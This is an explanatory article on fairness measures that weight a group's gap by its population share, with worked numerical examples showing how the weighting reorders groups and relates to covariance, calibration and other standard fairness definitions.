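# Fairness measures weighted by group size, and how a group's population share shapes them

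## Group gaps, population shares and the weighted measure

A weighted group disparity is the difference between a classifier's performance rate on one group and its rate on the whole population, multiplied by the group's share of the population. Under the corresponding definition of fairness, a classifier is fair if this product stays at or below a chosen threshold for every group examined. More common definitions use the difference alone. Multiplying by the share changes which groups fail the test, sometimes drastically, and researchers disagree about whether this is a sensible allowance for limited data or a lower standard for small minorities.

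### Classifiers, rates and gaps

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. In most of the fairness literature there are two: a positive decision, such as approving a loan, and a negative one. Each person also has a true label, which is the fact the decision ought to track, such as whether the applicant would repay. A positive decision can be unwelcome, such as a mistaken match in face-search software.

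Four rates will be enough to describe how a classifier performs:

- The approval rate is the fraction of people who get a positive decision.
- The false positive rate is the fraction who get a positive decision among people whose true label is negative.
- The true positive rate is the fraction who get a positive decision among people whose true label is positive.
- Accuracy is the fraction of people whose decision agrees with their true label.

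Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the guide to an open-source library for checking models, calls the approval rate the "selection rate". An auditor (someone who checks a finished model for groups that breach a fairness standard) can calculate it from the decisions alone. The other three measures require true labels, which are often expensive to collect.

An auditor can compute any of these rates over everyone or over a single group. Write G for a group, meaning a set of people who share one or more attributes, such as women over 60. Write m(G) for the model's rate within G and m(·) for its rate over everyone. The gap for G is the absolute difference between the two, so it is never negative, and a group that does better than average has a gap just as a group that does worse has one. The plain condition for fairness limits this gap:

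|m(G) − m(·)| ≤ t, for every group G,

where t is some small number that the auditor picks. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, take a condition of this kind to be the typical way of understanding algorithmic fairness, with many published definitions as special cases.

The weighted condition comes from the computer scientists Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, who wanted to check very many groups at once and added the share because rates for small groups are hard to estimate. With α(G) for the fraction of the population that belongs to G, it reads:

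α(G) |m(G) − m(·)| ≤ γ, for every group G.

The left-hand side is the weighted disparity and γ is the threshold. The 2019 paper *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* treats both conditions as versions of one form, in which a rule assigns each group a weight. Each group's weight is 1 in the plain condition and equals the group's size in the other.

The two thresholds are on different scales, and a weighted one is easy to misjudge. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on predicting violent crime in American communities, which started from a classifier whose largest weighted disparity was 0.026. The paper translates this as, for example, a 26-point difference in false positive rate for a group that makes up 10 percent of the population. (Strictly, the group's members with negative labels must make up the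 10 percent.) But because the measure multiplies the difference by the group's share, 0.026 could equally stand for a 52-point difference in a group half that size, or a difference of about 5 points in a group that contains half the population.

### Why audits look at combinations of attributes

Both conditions apply to "every group", so an audit's result depends a good deal on which groups the auditor lists. The obvious list, with a few entries for race, a few for gender and perhaps some age bands, is too short, as Kearns and colleagues' best-known example shows.

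Suppose half of a population is black and half white, half are men and half women, and race and gender are independent. A classifier approves black men and white women and rejects everyone else. It therefore approves half of all men, half of all women, half of all black people and half of all white people. The overall approval rate is also one half, so each of these four groups has a gap of zero, and the classifier passes any test that takes one attribute at a time. But each of the four combinations of race and gender has an approval rate of either 0 or 1, and therefore a gap of 0.5. Since each combination makes up a quarter of the population, its weighted disparity is 0.125. The same thing happens with false positive rates if the true labels are decided by a coin toss unrelated to race or gender. Kearns and colleagues named this problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing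 electoral districts to favor one party, though they note that it can happen unintentionally.

The example is artificial, so in the follow-up study Kearns and colleagues tested whether ordinary classifiers behave this way, using four datasets on crime rates, bar examinations, school performance and income. They trained classifiers to equalise false positive rates across groups defined by a single attribute, then searched for combinations of attributes for which the classifiers did badly. On three of the four datasets, these classifiers did much worse on combinations than classifiers trained to account for them. On the bar examination data, the single-attribute requirement was very nearly enough. The datasets were small (the largest had 2,053 records), and the researchers measured everything on the same records they had used for training, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. They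 also used the weighted disparity to measure violations, so the ones they found mostly involve sizeable groups, and the study has little bearing on very small groups.

A more recent case comes from Britain, where police and other agencies run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory searched a separate database of about 180,000 images for people who were not in it, and counted how often the software proposed a match anyway. At one setting, it did so in 2.7 percent of searches overall and 5.5 percent of searches for Black people. The rate was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men. An auditor who split the results only by race would have reported a raised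 rate for Black men, whose rate was well below average, and a little over half the true rate for Black women.

The laboratory picked that setting because differences between groups were visible there. At a stricter setting, the overall rate dropped to 0.2 percent and the differences were too small to be statistically significant. Trained staff also review every proposed match before police act on it, and by December 2025 the Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm. The average at the first setting still obscured two quite different rates.

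So auditors have reason to examine intersectional groups, which are defined by several attributes at once. But they cannot examine every possible set of people. As Kearns and colleagues point out, any classifier that makes mistakes is "unfair" to the set of people it misclassifies. No imperfect model could pass a test that counted that set as a group. Auditors therefore usually consider only groups that can be described by a fixed list of attributes.

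Even then the number of groups grows very quickly. With n attributes that each take two values, there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is 4 for two attributes, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. Real attributes often have more than two values. Himmelreich and colleagues work through a plausible European list with three two-valued attributes, a three-valued gender category, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. This list produces 2,592 groups, even without age. An audit with records on 10,000 people would have fewer than four people per group on average, and many groups would have one member or none because people are not spread evenly. Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* advises auditors to report the number of people in each group alongside its rate.

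A rate for a handful of people is nearly worthless as an estimate. For a group of one, accuracy can only be 0 or 1, however good the classifier is. The police test shows that much larger groups can also be too small. The laboratory aimed for a balanced mix, but its 401 recruits included only 60 Black women, 51 Black men and 8 women of mixed or other ethnicity. The 9.9 percent figure for Black women has a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate) of 2.6 percentage points, against 0.5 points for the whole cohort. That was precise enough to separate Black women from Black men only because the difference was so large. A smaller difference or a smaller group would have left it unclear whether the two rates differed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, say that with limited data there is no hope of guaranteeing fairness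 for all of the combinations. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) takes its name from the point at which the uncertainty in an estimate becomes larger than the disparity an auditor is trying to measure.

One response is to weight the gap by group size, and researchers still do this. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) applies the weight to clustering, in which a program sorts people into clusters without any true labels. In its example, a population of n people is divided evenly between two clusters, and one group has a single member. That member must be in one of the two clusters, so the group's plain gap is 1 (the paper adds up the differences for both clusters), while its weighted gap is 1/n.

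### Four groups and 10,000 people

The effects of the weight are easier to see with groups an auditor might care about than with the extreme case of a group of one. In the example used throughout, a classifier makes one decision about each of 10,000 people. Each person belongs to exactly one of four groups, A, B, C and D, and the rate being compared is accuracy.

| Group | People | Share | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted disparity | Errors, compared with the average rate |
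|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.024 | 0.0144 | 144 fewer |
| B | 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.016 | 0.0048 | 48 more |
| C | 900 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.076 | 0.0068 | 68 more |
| D | 100 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.276 | 0.0028 | 28 more |

The overall accuracy is the average of the four groups' accuracies, weighted by population share: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.86 + 0.09 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.876. Each group's gap is the absolute difference between its accuracy and the overall accuracy, and its weighted disparity is that gap times its share.

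If the auditor applies the plain condition with a threshold of 0.05, groups C and D fail. Most people would expect this, since the classifier gets one decision in five wrong for C and two in five for D.

If the auditor now applies the weighted condition with a threshold of 0.01, groups B, C and D pass, and only A, the group the classifier serves best, fails.

This result comes from two features of the measure. First, the gap is an absolute difference, so being better off than average counts as a departure from equality. This is also true of the plain condition, where a threshold of 0.02 would flag A along with C and D. Second, the weight reorders the groups. From largest to smallest, the order is D, C, A, B by gap and A, C, B, D by weighted disparity. Someone worried about D cannot fix this with a stricter threshold, because D now comes last and any weighted threshold low enough to flag it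 also flags the other three. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) similarly observes that in populations with many groups, the relatively bigger ones tend to determine the largest weighted disparity.

The result is less strange if the product is read as a count of people. Multiplying a group's weighted disparity by the size of the population gives the number of decisions by which the group departs from the average. The classifier makes 40 errors among the 100 members of D. At the overall error rate of 12.4 percent it would have made about 12, so D suffers about 28 extra errors, which is 10,000 times its weighted disparity of 0.0028. Among the 6,000 members of A it makes 600 errors, 144 fewer than the 744 expected at the overall rate. The departures of the four groups sum to zero because the overall rate is an average over the same people, so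 the 144 errors that A avoids equal the extra errors of B, C and D combined (48, 68.4 and 27.6 before rounding).

The weighted disparity reflects the number of decisions involved, so A is the largest departure from equal treatment in the population and D the smallest. The gap reflects the risk to each member, which doesn't depend on group size, and it ranks the groups differently. A member of D faces a 40 percent chance of a wrong decision, compared with 10 percent for a member of A.

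It is unclear which of these a fairness standard should limit, or whether the choice should be the same for approval rates and false positive rates as for accuracy. The example also takes D's accuracy of 0.60 as known, but in practice an auditor would have to estimate it from at most 100 people. How much of the case for the weight depends on such estimates being unreliable, and would it hold if the auditor had plenty of data? If more members of D entered the records and the classifier kept making mistakes at the same rate, should the verdict on the classifier change? Do the 100 people in D have a complaint against a standard that their group meets more comfortably than any other group does?

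## Which fairness definitions fit the form

The four-group example compared accuracies, but Kearns and colleagues defined the weighted condition for the approval rate and the false positive rate, using a different weight for each. Most standard fairness definitions also have a weighted version, and each needs a weight based on the people its rate covers.

### The two original definitions

Kearns and colleagues start with a collection of groups and a threshold γ between 0 and 1. A classifier satisfies statistical parity subgroup fairness if, for every group G in the collection,

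Pr[G] × |Pr[approved] − Pr[approved | G]| ≤ γ.

Pr stands for a fraction of the population, so Pr[G] is the share α(G). The bar inside the brackets means "among", so the last term is the approval rate among members of G. A classifier satisfies false positive subgroup fairness if, for every G,

Pr[G and negative label] × |Pr[approved | negative label] − Pr[approved | G and negative label]| ≤ γ.

Here the gap is between false positive rates. Only people with negative labels can be false positives, so the weight is the fraction of the whole population who belong to G and have a negative label. This differs from both G's share of the whole population and G's share of the people with negative labels.

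To show this with the running example, suppose the decision is about loans, and the 10,000 people and the 100 members of D divide as follows.

| True label and decision | Everyone | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 6,960 | 30 |
| Would repay, rejected | 1,040 | 30 |
| Would not repay, approved | 200 | 10 |
| Would not repay, rejected | 1,800 | 30 |

The accuracies are the same as before, 0.876 overall and 0.60 in D. The false positive rate is 200 in 2,000, or 0.10, overall and 10 in 40, or 0.25, in D. The weight is the share of all people who are in D and have negative labels, which is 40 in 10,000, or 0.004. This is smaller than D's share of all people (1 percent) and its share of people with negative labels (2 percent). The weighted disparity is the weight times the difference between the two rates, 0.004 × 0.15 = 0.0006. This equals 6 people in 10,000, the number of false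 positives D has beyond the 4 it would have at the overall rate.

An auditor who used D's share of everyone as the weight would get 0.0015 instead. This mistake is easy to make because restatements of the definition often simplify the weight. Himmelreich and colleagues, for instance, write it as Pr(G) for every measure m. That is correct for approval rates and accuracy. For false positive rates, it is correct only if "the population" means the people with negative labels, and then the threshold is on a different scale.

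Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) give the conversion between the scales in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*. The false positive version equals the statistical parity version, calculated only on people with negative labels, times the fraction of the population with negative labels. For D this is 0.2 × (0.02 × 0.15) = 0.0006, as before. An auditor can therefore check for false positive fairness by discarding everyone with a positive label and testing the rest for statistical parity, as Kearns and colleagues do in their proofs. In the example, the auditor would also have to multiply the threshold by five.

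Kearns and colleagues describe γ as combining two allowances. The auditor may ignore a group if the group or its complement (everyone outside it) is a small part of the population, and the rates of the remaining groups may differ somewhat from the overall rate. A group and its complement always have the same weighted disparity because departures from the average sum to zero across the population. The 9,900 people outside D have an accuracy of 0.8788 and a gap of only 0.0028. Multiplying that gap by their population share of 0.99 gives a weighted disparity of 0.0028, the same as D's.

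Němeček and colleagues offer another reading of the product. The statistical parity version multiplies out to |Pr[G] × Pr[approved] − Pr[G and approved]|, which measures how far group membership and approval are from being independent. If approval were independent of membership in D, approved members of D would make up 0.01 × 0.716, or about 0.72 percent, of the population. They actually make up 0.40 percent, and the weighted disparity is the difference between these two shares.

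### Matching weights for the standard definitions

The same method works for other rates. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) write six common rates in one form in *De-Biasing the Bias*, which studies health-care algorithms when records of patients' race are missing or unreliable. Each rate has two yes-or-no conditions. The first determines which people count, and the second determines which of them have the outcome of interest. For the false positive rate, the first condition is a negative label and the second is a positive decision. For the error rate (one minus accuracy), which they use instead of accuracy, everyone counts.

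Kearns and colleagues weight both of their definitions by the fraction of the population who belong to the group and meet the first condition. This fraction is also the denominator of each rate in Wastvedt and colleagues' form, although they do not weight anything by group size. So the matching weight for any rate of this kind is its own denominator. When an auditor multiplies the gap by this weight, the denominator cancels, leaving a difference between two fractions of the whole population.

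The table applies this to the usual definitions. Bian and You (2025) state most of them formally in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*.

| Definition | Rate m | People who count | Matching weight | Weight for D | Gap for D | Weighted disparity for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Approval rate | Everyone | Fraction in G | 0.010 | 0.316 | 0.0032 |
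| Accuracy parity | Accuracy | Everyone | Fraction in G | 0.010 | 0.276 | 0.0028 |
| Equal false positive rates | Approval rate | Those with negative labels | Fraction in G with a negative label | 0.004 | 0.150 | 0.0006 |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rate | Those with positive labels | Fraction in G with a positive label | 0.006 | 0.370 | 0.0022 |
| Predictive parity | Rate of positive labels | Those approved | Fraction in G and approved | 0.004 | 0.222 | 0.0009 |

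Equalized odds combines the third and fourth rows. It requires approval rates to be equal across groups among people with negative labels and, separately, among people with positive labels. Each group therefore has two gaps, each with its own weight. An auditor would normally take the larger product of gap and weight, which for D is 0.0022.

The term "equal opportunity" refers to different conditions in different papers. Bian and You define it for people with positive labels, such as applicants who would repay, and call the condition on false positives "predictive equality". Kearns and colleagues use "equal opportunity" for equal false positive rates. They omit the version for positive labels because the argument is symmetric, so the first, third and fourth rows are all theirs in substance. The weighted forms of accuracy parity and predictive parity are extensions that follow the same rule.

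For predictive parity the extension has an odd property. The rate is the fraction of approved people who would repay, so its denominator depends on whom the classifier approves. In the other rows the population fixes the weight, whereas here the classifier can change it. Suppose the classifier approved only 4 members of D instead of 40, and 3 of the 4 would repay. The rate in D would still be 0.75 and the gap would hardly move, but the weight would fall to 0.0004 and the weighted disparity to about a tenth of its old value. By this measure the classifier would look fairer to D after rejecting nearly all of its members. (Statistical parity would register the change, since D's weighted disparity in approval rates would roughly double.)

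Researchers also use the joint weight outside the original setting. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) reports false positive disparities on online comments, grouped by the religions they mention. Many comments mention more than one religion, so the groups overlap. Each group's weight is the fraction of comments that belong to it and have a negative label. The comparator is slightly different because it is an average over the religious groups alone, excluding comments that mention no religion.

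Bian and You state statistical parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity as differences between two groups. *M²FGB* (2025), which presents a training method for subgroup fairness, gives a general form in which the disparity is the highest group rate minus the lowest. In the running example, that is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. This gap belongs to a pair of groups, so there is no single population share to multiply it by.

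Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, compare each group with everyone else, and they restate the definition of Kearns and colleagues the same way. They say this typically differs minimally from comparing with the whole population, especially for small groups. D's gap is 0.279 against everyone else and 0.276 against the whole population. For A, which makes up most of the population, comparing with everyone else raises the gap from 0.024 to 0.060 and the weighted disparity from 0.0144 to 0.036.

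The change also breaks the symmetry between a group and its complement. D and the other 9,900 people have the same gap of 0.279 when each is measured against everyone else, but their shares are 0.01 and 0.99, so their weighted gaps are 0.0028 and 0.276. If an auditor's list contained both, weighting would barely reduce the disparity the audit found, because the complement's weighted gap is nearly as large as the original gap. Ferrara and colleagues examine combinations of attributes, which seldom include complements. Kearns and colleagues, however, assume in their proofs that every group's complement is on the list, so the choice of comparator would matter there.

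### Calibration and multicalibration

Calibration applies to models that output a score, such as a 0.8 chance of repaying, rather than a yes or no. A model is calibrated if, among people who get the same score, the fraction with positive labels equals that score. Multicalibration requires this within every group in a large collection. Kearns and colleagues call it the calibration "analogue" of their definitions.

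Calibration fits the form if the score replaces m(·), because a calibration test compares the rate within the group with the score. Suppose a model gives 20 members of D a score of 0.8 and only 10 of them repay. The rate is 0.5, so the gap is 0.3. Only the members of D with that score count toward the weight, which is 20 in 10,000, so the product is 0.0006.

Whether multicalibration includes such a weight depends on the paper. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses a definition that does. For each group, it adds up products like the one above over all the scores, and the model's error is the largest total for any group. A group's total equals its share times the average calibration error among its members, so this is in effect a weighted disparity. Bian and You state the original 2018 definition, by Hébert-Johnson and co-workers, without a factor for group size. The calibration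 error within each group must stay below a fixed tolerance, though the model may miss this target on a small fraction of the group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* lists the original guarantee as one that also assumes a minimum group size.

Recent work has mostly moved toward building group size into the error. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) gives the usual reason, that smaller groups appear less often in samples. Its definition averages the error over the whole population, counting non-members as zero, so the average shrinks as the group gets smaller. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) starts from a similarly general definition, which lets the auditor replace group membership with other functions of a person's features, such as the output of a decision tree. Using group membership itself recovers the subgroup definitions.

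But some definitions use a weight other than the share. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) divides each group's calibration error by the size of the chance variation expected in it, which makes the weight roughly proportional to the square root of the number of people in the group. A group with a hundredth of the population then gets about a tenth of the weight that the whole population would get, instead of a hundredth. *MCGrad* (2025), which describes a multicalibration method for web-scale platforms, notes that definitions of the term vary in the literature. It uses one that matches Guy and colleagues' measure when each group has a suitable scale of its own. A reader who sees that a model is "multicalibrated to within 0.01" therefore needs to know which definition applies before drawing any conclusion about small groups.

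### The share as one weight among several

The variety in multicalibration suggests treating the weight as something the auditor chooses. In *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, Khani, Raghunathan and Liang do this for fairness definitions in general. They take any loss, meaning a number that records how badly the model does on one person, and any weighting function w that gives each group a weight between 0 and 1. The quantity of interest is

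the maximum, over all groups G, of w(G) × |average loss in G − average loss overall|.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate, and the gap in error rate is the same as the gap in accuracy. The maximum is taken over every possible group, so the weighting function also determines which groups the measure considers, by giving the others a weight of 0.

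Khani and co-authors sort earlier fairness definitions into three families by their weights. Among groups A to D, the worst case is a different group under each of the three weights.

| Family | Weight w(G) | Largest value in the example | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group fairness | 1 for named groups, 0 for all others | 0.276 | D |
| Subgroup fairness | The share for groups in a chosen collection, 0 for all others | 0.0144 | A |
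| Large-group fairness | 1 if the share reaches a cut-off, 0 if not | 0.076 (with a cut-off of 0.05) | C |

The first two families are the plain and weighted conditions. Khani and co-authors trace the third, large-group fairness, to work by Hashimoto and others on protecting groups when nobody has recorded who belongs to which. Large-group fairness covers every large enough set of people, whatever they have in common, but the table applies the size cut-off only to the example's four groups.

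They also study weights between these by raising the share to a power k. Setting k = 1 gives the share itself, and a k near 0 gives almost equal weights. With k = 1/2, which is close to Guy and colleagues' rule for calibration, D again comes first at 0.0276, ahead of C at 0.0228.

Khani and co-authors describe equal opportunity as the case where the loss captures false positives and the weight is 1 on sensitive groups. But averaging that loss over everyone in a group does not give the false positive rate, which covers only people with negative labels. Group D has 10 false positives among 100 members, so its average loss is 0.10, while its false positive rate is 0.25. To match the standard definition, the auditor has to restrict the whole calculation to people with negative labels. In their experiments, Khani and co-authors separate people by true label because a wrong approval and a wrong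 rejection can do different amounts of harm.

### How far the share unifies the definitions

It is tempting to say that the weighted disparity generalizes all of these definitions, since each has a version with a matching weight. At a threshold of zero this is true. A product is zero only if one of its factors is, so for any group of positive size the weighted disparity is zero exactly when the gap is zero. Perfect statistical parity is the same condition with the weight or without it. (For the narrower rates the group also needs some of the people who count. A group in which everyone would repay has no false positive rate, and its weight is zero.)

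The weighted and plain conditions agree when the threshold is zero, but not above it. A weighted threshold γ permits a gap of up to γ/α(G), which depends on the group, while a plain threshold t permits the same gap for every group. When two groups differ in size, no single t equals γ/α(G) for both, so one condition can't be turned into the other. With γ = 0.01, A may have a gap of up to about 0.017 and C a gap of up to about 0.11.

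Each condition implies a loose version of the other. A classifier that passes the plain condition at t also passes the weighted one at γ = t, because no share is larger than 1. In the other direction, passing the weighted condition at γ guarantees the plain one only at a threshold of γ divided by the smallest share. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 for all four groups would take γ = 0.0005, which would limit A's gap to about 0.0008. The conversion is exact only if every group has the same share, as with the four combinations of race and gender in the gerrymandering example, where the weighted threshold is a quarter of the plain one.

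Maximum subgroup discrepancy, by contrast, is the same as the weighted disparity in approval rates up to scale. It compares a group's share of the approved people with its share of the rejected people, and takes the largest difference over all groups. Group D makes up 0.56 percent of the approved and 2.11 percent of the rejected, a difference of 0.0155. Němeček and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the weighted disparity divided by Pr[approved] × Pr[rejected]. In the example, that product is 0.716 × 0.284, or about 0.203, and 0.00316 divided by 0.203 is 0.0155.

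The divisor is the same for every group, so for a given classifier both measures rank the groups identically, and an auditor can rescale the threshold to get the same verdict. The factor that links the two versions of false positive fairness is also the same for every group, so an auditor can adjust for it in the same way. But a group's population share varies from group to group, so rescaling the threshold can't correct for it.

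The general weight of Khani and co-authors unifies the definitions, and a group's population share is one choice of weight. This agrees with Himmelreich and colleagues, who treat the unweighted gap as typical and present weighting by share as Kearns and colleagues' relaxation of it. Describing the weighted condition as the true meaning of the standard definitions would reverse this history and hide a decision about how much small groups should count.

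Another general form confirms that the standard definitions don't need the share as a weight. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, wanted to know how much fairness can change when developers add random noise to a model to conceal whether any one person's record was in the training data. They needed a form that covers several definitions at once, and wrote the fairness level of a group G as

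F(G) = C₀(G) + the sum, over all groups H, of C(G, H) × accuracy in H.

The C's are constants that may depend on the groups, and typically on their sizes, but not on the classifier. For accuracy parity, C₀(G) is 0, the constant on G's own accuracy is 1 − α(G), and the constant on each other group's accuracy is minus that group's share. For D this gives

0.99 × 0.60 − 0.60 × 0.90 − 0.30 × 0.86 − 0.09 × 0.80 = −0.276.

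Shares appear in every term, but only to build the overall accuracy, so the result is the plain gap, with a minus sign because D is worse off than average. Multiplying all the constants by D's share would give −0.00276, the weighted disparity with a sign. That would still fit the form, but none of the four definitions that Mangold and colleagues work through includes the extra factor.

Equalized odds and equal opportunity fit in the same way once the groups are split by true label. Statistical parity also fits, but it compares approval rates rather than accuracies, so C₀(G) has to correct for the difference between the share of positive labels in the whole population and in the group. These shares are 0.80 for everyone and 0.60 for D, so the constant is 0.2. Predictive parity, which is not among the four, can't be written this way because its denominator depends on whom the classifier approves,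 so the constants would have to depend on the classifier.

The general form of Mangold and colleagues keeps the sign, so it distinguishes A, which does better than average, from D. It also allows any comparator; for example, constants of 1 and −1 give the difference between two groups. The general form of Khani and co-authors accepts any loss and shows the weight as a separate choice. Mangold and colleagues prove that two similar models have similar fairness levels, with a bound on the difference that is proportional to the size of the constants. The bound therefore also holds for weighted disparities, and is smaller by a factor of the group's share.

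### Definitions outside the form

Ratio rules divide one rate by another. The best known is the 80 percent rule, which, as Bian and You state it, requires the disadvantaged group's approval rate to be at least 0.8 times the privileged group's. Ferrara and colleagues mention the rule as an example of a 0.2 threshold on the difference between rates, but the two are not equivalent. Approval rates of 10 percent and 5 percent differ by only 5 percentage points, well within the 0.2 threshold, but their ratio is 0.5, which fails the 80 percent rule. If the comparator is the overall rate, dividing the gap by m(·) does make it a measure based on a ratio. But the factor 1/m(·) depends on the classifier and is the same for every group, so it cannot weight groups by importance.

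Individual fairness doesn't use groups, so it involves no group rate or population share. In Bian and You's version, the difference between the model's scores for two people must be no more than a constant times the distance between them, on some agreed measure of similarity. Kearns and colleagues nevertheless see subgroup fairness as a middle ground between the usual group definitions and individual ones. They note that one individual definition, by Joseph and co-workers, amounts in part to equal false positive rates across groups of one person, where the "rate" reflects the randomness of the classifier itself. The unweighted condition can reach that definition by admitting ever smaller groups, but the weighted condition can't do so at any useful threshold, because in a population of 10,000 a group of one has a weighted disparity of at most 0.0001.

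Minimum performance standards do not compare groups. Himmelreich and colleagues propose requiring that m(G) reach some level c in every group, and *M²FGB* describes training methods that minimize the worst group's loss. Neither approach has a term for the overall rate. Suppose the classifier's accuracy for A, B and C fell to 0.60, the level of D. Every gap and every weighted disparity would vanish, although nobody would be better off. All four groups would now fall below a floor of 0.70, which only D failed before. Kearns and colleagues similarly note that a classifier satisfies their own definitions perfectly if it approves everyone or rejects everyone.

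## How the measure depends on a group's share

A group's share affects the weighted disparity in two ways. It multiplies the gap, and it also helps to determine the gap, because the group's own members count toward the overall rate. A larger group gets a larger weight, but it also pulls the overall rate closer to its own. To see how these effects combine, suppose that the classifier's rate within each group stays fixed and only the shares change, as might happen if a lender took the same model to a city with a different mix of people. (Adding records about a group can also change the model itself, which is a separate matter.)

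### The weighted disparity as a covariance

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. For the weighted disparity, the two quantities are yes-or-no facts about each person. Let s be 1 if the person belongs to G and 0 if not, and let h be 1 if the outcome of interest occurs, such as a correct decision, and 0 if not. Then:

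- The average of s is the group's share, α(G).
- The average of h is the overall rate, m(·).
- The product of s and h is 1 only for members of G who have the outcome. They make up a fraction α(G) × m(G) of the population, which is therefore the average of the product.

The covariance is

Cov(s, h) = α(G) m(G) − α(G) m(·) = α(G) (m(G) − m(·)),

and the weighted disparity is its absolute value. In the running example, 60 of the 10,000 people are members of D with a correct decision, so D's covariance is 0.0060 − 0.01 × 0.876 = −0.00276. The sign is negative because D does worse than average.

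*FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation for any number of groups, and for numerical scores as well as yes-or-no outcomes. The derivation also shows why Němeček and colleagues could interpret the weighted disparity as a departure from independence, because two yes-or-no quantities are independent exactly when their covariance is zero.

The formula is older than the research on fair classifiers. In subgroup discovery, researchers search data for groups with unusual rates, and they need a score that balances how unusual a group is against its size. *Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery* (2011) describes one such score from 2000, weighted relative accuracy, which is a group's share times the difference between its rate and the overall rate. The weighted disparity is the absolute value of this score.

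Covariance also entered fair machine learning as a training constraint. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) describes the constraint as common and traces it to two papers from 2017. Developers who use it limit the covariance between group membership and the model's output. This covariance is a weighted disparity, so they give small groups less weight, whether or not they mean to.

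When non-overlapping groups are combined, their covariances add up, just as the groups' extra and avoided errors did in the running example. So if only one group in a population does better than average, no other group can have a larger weighted disparity. Group A had to have the largest in the example because the other three groups were all below average.

### One group and everyone else

The overall rate is an average of the rate in G and the rate among everyone else:

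m(·) = α m(G) + (1 − α) m(everyone else).

Subtracting this from m(G) gives

m(G) − m(·) = (1 − α) (m(G) − m(everyone else)).

If d is the absolute difference between the two rates on the right, the plain gap is (1 − α)d and the weighted disparity is α(1 − α)d. For A, d is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06, so the gap is 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.024 and the weighted disparity is 0.6 × 0.024 = 0.0144, as before.

The factor α(1 − α) is the variance of the membership variable s. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) gives the same result in reverse, as a theorem that the difference between two groups' approval rates equals the absolute covariance divided by this variance. The theorem helps in searching for the least fair model that someone could build from a given dataset. The shares are the same for every candidate model, so the model with the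 largest absolute covariance also has the largest difference in rates. But this equivalence fails across populations or groups with different shares.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) use a simple case in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* to show how much the share matters. A classifier gives a positive decision to 80 percent of a majority group and 10 percent of a minority group, so d is 0.7. The table gives the measures for several values of the worse-off group's share, including values above one half, where that group is no longer a minority.

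| Share of worse-off group | Overall positive rate | Plain gap | Weighted disparity | Share × difference from everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.793 | 0.693 | 0.0069 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 0.730 | 0.630 | 0.063 | 0.070 |
| 30% | 0.590 | 0.490 | 0.147 | 0.210 |
| 50% | 0.450 | 0.350 | 0.175 | 0.350 |
| 70% | 0.310 | 0.210 | 0.147 | 0.490 |
| 90% | 0.170 | 0.070 | 0.063 | 0.630 |

The weighted disparity rises with a group's share of the population until the group makes up half of it, and then falls. For small groups it is almost proportional to the share, so raising the share from 1 to 10 percent multiplies the weighted disparity by about nine. At a threshold of 0.01, the classifier passes if the minority is 1 percent of the population and fails if it is 2 percent, although in both cases members of the majority are eight times as likely to get a positive decision. Foulds and colleagues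 object to this on moral grounds. They also calculated the weighted disparity of each group in a set of census records and found that it tended to increase with the group's size.

The plain gap also depends on the group's share, but in the opposite direction. It falls from 0.693 to 0.070 as the group grows from 1 to 90 percent of the population, because the overall rate moves toward the group's own rate. The plain condition is therefore easier to meet for very large groups, and a group with 90 percent of the population can never have a plain gap above 0.1. The condition can still catch a large difference in such a population if the other 10 percent is on the list, because that group's gap is nine times as large.

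The factor α(1 − α) is largest at a share of one half, where it equals one quarter. The weighted disparity is therefore at most a quarter of the difference d, and since d is at most 1, it never exceeds 0.25. Kearns and colleagues allow any threshold from 0 to 1, but every classifier passes at 0.25 or above. Their gerrymandering example reaches this limit if the auditor treats black men and white women as one group, because that group is half the population and the classifier approves all of its members and nobody else. For false positives the limit is lower, because the measure also multiplies by the fraction of people with negative labels. That fraction is 0.2 in the loan example, so no group's weighted disparity in false positive rates could exceed 0.05.

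The factor also stays the same if α and 1 − α are swapped, which is why a group and its complement get the same value. Adding the complements of groups already on an auditor's list therefore cannot change the verdict. But an auditor also cannot tell from this value which side is worse off. In the table, 0.147 could describe a 30 percent minority that is either disadvantaged or favored. To tell which, an auditor needs the sign of the covariance or the two rates.

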